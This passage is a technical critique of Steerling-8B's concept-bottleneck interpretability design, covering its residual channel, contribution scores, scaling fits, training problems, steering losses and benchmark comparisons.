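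SIS also fails to detect leakage through the concept scores. A plain bottleneck has no side channel, so its SIS is 100% however much its scores leak. A penalty on the side channel could even increase leakage, because a jointly trained encoder can move information from the channel into the decimals of the concept scores. Debot and Marra prevented this by rounding the concepts and blocking the task gradient. Testing a model trained without those precautions would require rounding the scores and switching off the channel at the same time.

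## A language model trained with all the terms

Steerling-8B is an 8-billion-parameter language model that combines labelled concepts, unnamed units, a penalty on the covariance between the two, and a residual channel. Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and claims in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that any token the model generates can be traced to the input, to concepts people can understand, and to the training data. Madsen and colleagues described the training in detail in August. They work for Guide Labs, so the results are the developer's own.

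### From concepts to words

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, trained to predict words that have been replaced by a mask token. To write, it starts with a block of 64 mask tokens, fills in whichever position it is most confident about, and repeats until the block is complete. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the model learns to handle missing words, which gives users a meaningful baseline when they measure how much a word in the prompt mattered.

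In an ordinary transformer, the representation h at the last layer goes straight to the language modelling head. This is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the inner product h · W_y is the score, or logit, of token y. Steerling-8B puts a concept module in between, which passes on

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The vector k̂ is the sum of the embeddings of 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The vector û is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, and ε = h − k̂ − û is the remainder.

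Suppose h is (3, 4), and the only active named concept has an activation of 0.8 and the embedding (2, 0). Then k̂ is (1.6, 0). If û is (1, 3.5), the remainder ε is (0.4, 0.5). A token with the weights (1, 1) has a logit of 7, to which the named concept contributes 1.6, the unnamed concepts 4.5 and the remainder 0.9.

An automated pipeline produced the concept names. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, clustering reduced the tags to the final list, and a smaller classifier labelled about 11 billion passages. To check the names, Madsen and colleagues gave nine people lists of words typical of 100 of the concepts. In 55% of responses the person recognised a clear concept, and in 17% the list seemed incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison on 34 of the concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. These results are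 good evidence for the names, but they don't show whether the model's units match them.

### What each loss trains

The concept loss has to work with labels that say a passage contains a concept but not where. For each concept, it combines the activations k_t at the masked tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − Πₜ (1 − k_t)

Activations of 0.5 and 0.2 give a probability of 0.6, which cross-entropy compares with the label. One token with an activation of 0.63 gives about the same probability as a hundred tokens with activations of 0.01, so the loss does not favour the right location.

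The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to supply what the named ones leave out. In the example, if the named concept is labelled as present, its correct contribution is (2, 0), so the target for û is (1, 4) and the squared error is 0.25. Even if û reached this target, ε would still be (0.4, 0), because the named concept has an activation of 0.8 instead of 1.

The independence loss is the linear-kernel penalty on covariances between k̂ and û. Because of gradient detachment, this loss and the reconstruction loss update only the part of the network that computes û, so the concept loss is the only one of the three auxiliary losses that trains the transformer directly. The other two work like the losses of a sparse autoencoder fitted to a frozen model.

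Two further techniques affect how the language modelling loss reaches the concepts. Teacher forcing replaces the predicted k̂ with the one computed from the labels, at every step early in training and about half the time later. This keeps unreliable early predictions from affecting the output and gives the task loss fewer chances to cause leakage. A similar schedule replaces û with its target. Residual dropout randomly zeroes parts of ε, at a rate of 10% in pretraining, to reduce the model's reliance on it.

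### A bottleneck that lets everything through

Substituting the definition of ε into the sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

Whenever ε is intact, the language modelling head receives exactly the same vector as in an ordinary transformer. For example, if the named concept's activation falls from 0.8 to 0.1, k̂ becomes (0.2, 0), ε becomes (1.8, 0.5), and the logit is still 7. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) breaks the module into steps, where one step removes the concept information from the representation and the next adds it back.

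The module can therefore constrain the forward pass only when something disturbs the sum. Dropout does this during training. Teacher forcing and limits on the number of active concepts can do it too, if the model computes ε before applying them. Without such a disturbance, ε cancels any change in k̂, so the language modelling loss cannot adjust the concept embeddings unless the code treats ε as a constant.

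Madsen and colleagues correctly emphasise that the decomposition of each logit is exact, but an ordinary language model allows an equally exact one. A researcher could fit a sparse autoencoder to the last layer and count its reconstruction error as the remainder. The parts would sum to the logit because the head is linear and the remainder includes whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

An online forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a related objection. It describes the model as basically a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before the head, and argues that training the activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The algebra supports this worry, but the comparison with an autoencoder leaves out the concept loss, which does change the transformer, and the dropout, which rewards the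 model for putting useful information into the concepts. How far the output depends on the concepts has to be measured.

### Scores that can mislead

Madsen and colleagues measure this dependence with a concept contribution score:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

In the example, this ratio is 6.1/7, or 0.87. Steerling-8B averages 0.876, so concepts seem to account for most of each prediction.

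Because the score uses absolute values, contributions that cancel still count. If the named concepts add 5 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 5, and ε adds 1, the score is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the logit equals the contribution of ε.

The score is also computed for one token at a time, while the output probabilities depend on differences between the tokens' logits. Suppose the concepts add 7 to the logits of both "cat" and "dog", and ε adds 1 to "cat" and subtracts 1 from "dog". The score for "cat" is 0.875, nearly the same as Steerling-8B's, but ε alone determines which of the two words is more probable.

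The contribution score counts unnamed concepts as much as named ones, so a model with k̂ at zero and û equal to h would score a perfect 1. Rerunning the model without ε, and then without û as well, would show how much each contributes. In an experiment with models of about 1 billion parameters, removing ε raised the score to 1 by construction, but it reduced capability enough that Madsen and colleagues decided to keep ε, which suggests that a small share of the logits can matter a good deal.

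The concept loss of 0.002 on new text is also hard to interpret. If each passage had ten of the 33,732 labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0027. Its loss would be lower still if it matched each probability to how common the concept is. Precision and recall for individual concepts would be more informative.

The fourth score, known concept alignment, uses a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tokens whose logits a concept embedding raises most fit the concept's name. Steerling-8B averages 3.77, where 4 means that most tokens fit and 3 that many do not. None of the pretraining losses directly rewards this match, so the score is some of the better evidence that the embeddings represent the concepts they are named for. However, the rater is Mistral Small, which also tagged the original passages, so any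 quirk in how it interprets a concept could affect both the label and the score. The score also does not measure whether the concept is active at the right times.

### Does the cost stay fixed?

To find out how the drop in performance changes with scale, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of these four families, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets. They fitted a curve to find the lowest loss attainable at each budget, then fitted a power law to the four results. They used a separate fit to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

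| Family | Exponent of loss against compute | Estimated remaining loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

They conclude that concepts impose a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty. But the offset is in the exponents, so the gap in loss would not stay constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11% for the ordinary diffusion models and by 15% for those with concepts. If these rates held, the concept models would catch up with the ordinary ones and then overtake them.

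Madsen and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest concept models at a large disadvantage that shrinks as the rest of the network grows, which makes the concept models' curve steeper. This bias could hide whether the gap is constant, closing or even widening.

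The estimated remaining losses are another reason for caution. With unlimited scale, an autoregressive model's loss should approach the unpredictability of the text itself, which a concept module cannot reduce. But the estimate falls by 0.66 when the module is added, so the fitted curves are unreliable far beyond the data.

The data also cover less than the claimed "three orders of magnitude of compute". Budgets differ by a factor of 17 (1.2 orders of magnitude) in the ordinary families and by a factor of 31 (1.5 orders of magnitude) in the concept families.

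Within that range, the concept models improved at least as fast as the ordinary ones. This is evidence against a rapidly widening performance gap for this design, in which ε lets the transformer pass its representation through. All the runs gave each auxiliary loss a weight of 1, so they don't show how larger weights would affect performance. Madsen and colleagues list the masking schedule, the number of unnamed concepts, teacher forcing and the removal of ε among the design choices tested at 1 billion parameters, but they don't list the loss weights.

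### Predicting the large model

Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the scaling study. A curve fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts predicted a validation loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, which corresponds to a perplexity about 12% higher than predicted. A plain power law did much worse, predicting 2.25. This comparison tests how well the curve extrapolates, but it doesn't measure how much the concepts worsen performance. That would require a second model trained in the same way without the concept module.

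The four interpretability scores also improved with compute in both concept families. Madsen and colleagues extrapolated them with two formulas, one based on compute alone and one that treats parameters and training tokens separately:

| Score | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
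| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The paper highlights that the independence loss was better than the first formula predicted, but it was two and a half times as high as the second formula predicted. The second formula fitted the small models more closely, explaining 94% of the variance in this loss, compared with 75% for the first.

Increasing model size mainly improved the concept and independence losses, while adding training text mainly improved alignment. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to balance these scores against each other as well as against capability.

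### What went wrong in pretraining

Pretraining covered 1.2 trillion tokens. The independence loss stayed low for most of the run but rose sharply in the last third, to a peak of about 2.7. There was no sign of this rise in the small ablations.

Madsen and colleagues found that the rise coincided with two scheduled changes. The share of masked tokens was climbing from around 20% towards 80%, which left the model little context, and teacher forcing had fallen to its lower levels. They argue that with less guidance from the labels, the named and unnamed concepts came to hold overlapping information. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but they inferred it by comparing curves and did not test each change separately.

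Part of the rise could also come from the formula. The independence loss equals m − 1 times the average squared covariance, where m is the number of masked tokens. Raising the share of masked tokens from 20% to 80% therefore roughly quadruples the loss even if the covariances stay the same. This would affect the validation score only if validation used the same masking schedule.

Accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, also peaked halfway through training and then fell by about a quarter. A later experiment suggests that the masking caused this drop, rather than the interpretability losses. Training the final pretraining checkpoint on 10 billion more tokens with masking rates spread evenly raised MMLU accuracy from 29.8% to 41.6%, while the same amount of training with about 80% masking left it at 28.0%.

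The model also responded poorly to steering. Madsen and colleagues steered it towards a concept by adding the direction of the concept's embedding to the transformer's representation over several layers. For about a third of concepts, the concept's activation stayed near zero no matter how strongly they steered. They attribute this failure to training that never included such additions.

None of the three auxiliary losses rules this out. The concept loss trains a concept's activation to respond to text, and the concept's embedding determines its effect on the output, but nothing requires the activation to respond to that embedding. Brzozowski and Chung address a similar gap in sparse autoencoders by fixing the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1.

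### Repairs and their results

Guide Labs then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens in a stage called mid-training. It spread the masking rates evenly, phased out teacher forcing, and raised the dropout on ε from 10% to 30%. It also limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

Once the model always used its own detached prediction for û, the old independence loss could not change the transformer. Madsen and colleagues therefore split it into two equally weighted penalties, one on the covariance between û and k̂ and one on the covariance between ε and k̂. The second penalty can change the transformer because ε depends on h.

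| Score | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Mid-training lowered the independence loss by 19%, and Madsen and colleagues credit the new penalty. But other changes made at the same time can lower the loss much more. In the scaling study, it fell by a factor of 3 to 10 during a final phase that added no new penalty but ended teacher forcing for the named concepts, limited the number of active concepts and reduced the learning rate.

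During instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, the independence loss rose again, above its pretraining peak, even though the same readability losses were still in use. Including the penalty in training therefore did not keep the covariance low. Madsen and colleagues suggest that answers and questions contain different concepts, which may make the concepts harder to predict. The contribution and alignment scores rose over the same period, so a better score on one property is little evidence of better scores on the others.

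For steering, they added two losses during four short phases of mid-training. When they inject concept c at a token, the first loss, −ln k_c, pushes the concept's activation k_c towards 1. The second is the negative logarithm of the total probability of words typical of the concept. Both losses apply only where a word expresses the concept, so they needed a separate set of 400 million tokens labelled word by word. They turned off the usual readability losses during these phases.

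These losses were tested by comparing two runs of 10 billion tokens that differed only in whether they included the steering phases. A language model rated the steered texts from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and for quality. With the steering phases, the harmonic mean of the two ratings rose from 1.088 to 1.189. MMLU rose from 37.0% to 38.4%, while GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 43.1% to 41.5%. The other three benchmarks changed by less than a point. With only one run of each kind, small differences could be chance, but this is the clearest case in the paper of an added loss producing its intended behaviour with little effect on capability.

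The full model improved as well, though steering still has to compete with simply asking for the concept in the prompt:

| Method | Concept expressed | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly but damages the text. Even after the repair, its combined score is no higher than prompting's was on the earlier version of the model.

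Pretraining never rewarded embeddings for promoting related words, but the second steering loss nearly does. The small rise in alignment during mid-training is therefore not a side effect of other objectives, as earlier alignment was.

### Comparison with other language models

Madsen and colleagues compare the mid-trained model with six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Over seven benchmarks it averages 51.6%, and the other models average 57.8%, so it is about 11% below them in relative terms. Two of the benchmarks test mathematics, and leaving these out changes the picture:

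| Model | All seven benchmarks (%) | Without mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

Steerling-8B scores higher than LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek across all seven benchmarks combined, but it ranks last when mathematics is excluded. Its mid-training included about 16 billion tokens of mathematical text, and its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during that stage. Its lead over the two older models therefore comes more from the choice of training data than from the concepts.

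The gap is wider after instruction tuning. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 33.6%, which is 26% lower than the 45.4% average of five comparable models.

These comparisons show that a model with a concept module can score in the general range of other open models, but they can't isolate the module's effect on performance. The other models were trained on different text and with different amounts of compute, and all but LLaDA are autoregressive, unlike the model with the module. Any of these differences could have lowered that model's scores or kept the gap from being larger.

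### Smaller models and sparser weights

Barbiero and colleagues claim more for their small language models, which they say match opaque ones "without making any compromise on interpretability", though the match depends on the residual. They train these models on simple stories, which is a much easier task. Their design also keeps the residual from affecting the readable part, whereas in Steerling-8B any change in the concepts also changes ε.

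If only named concepts count, Steerling-8B does not meet their requirement that fixing the concepts fixes the output, because û and ε can change while k̂ stays the same. Their own models also fail it when the residual is on.

They also require that a user be able to reason about the combination of concepts, and give a rule with a thousand conditions as an example that fails. Limiting Steerling-8B to 160 active concepts per token is a large improvement on the full list of nearly 135,000, but a person checking a 20-token sentence would still have to read up to 3,200 contributions, most of them from concepts that had no name during training.

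In 2025 OpenAI presented weight-sparse transformers, whose training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Researchers then prune the network to find the small circuit that performs a particular task. The method needs no concept labels and is meant to make the computation itself readable, while Steerling-8B explains only the last representation before the output, not the layers that produce it. Sparser weights reduce capability at a given model size, and the circuits OpenAI traced were for simple tasks in models far smaller than Steerling-8B.
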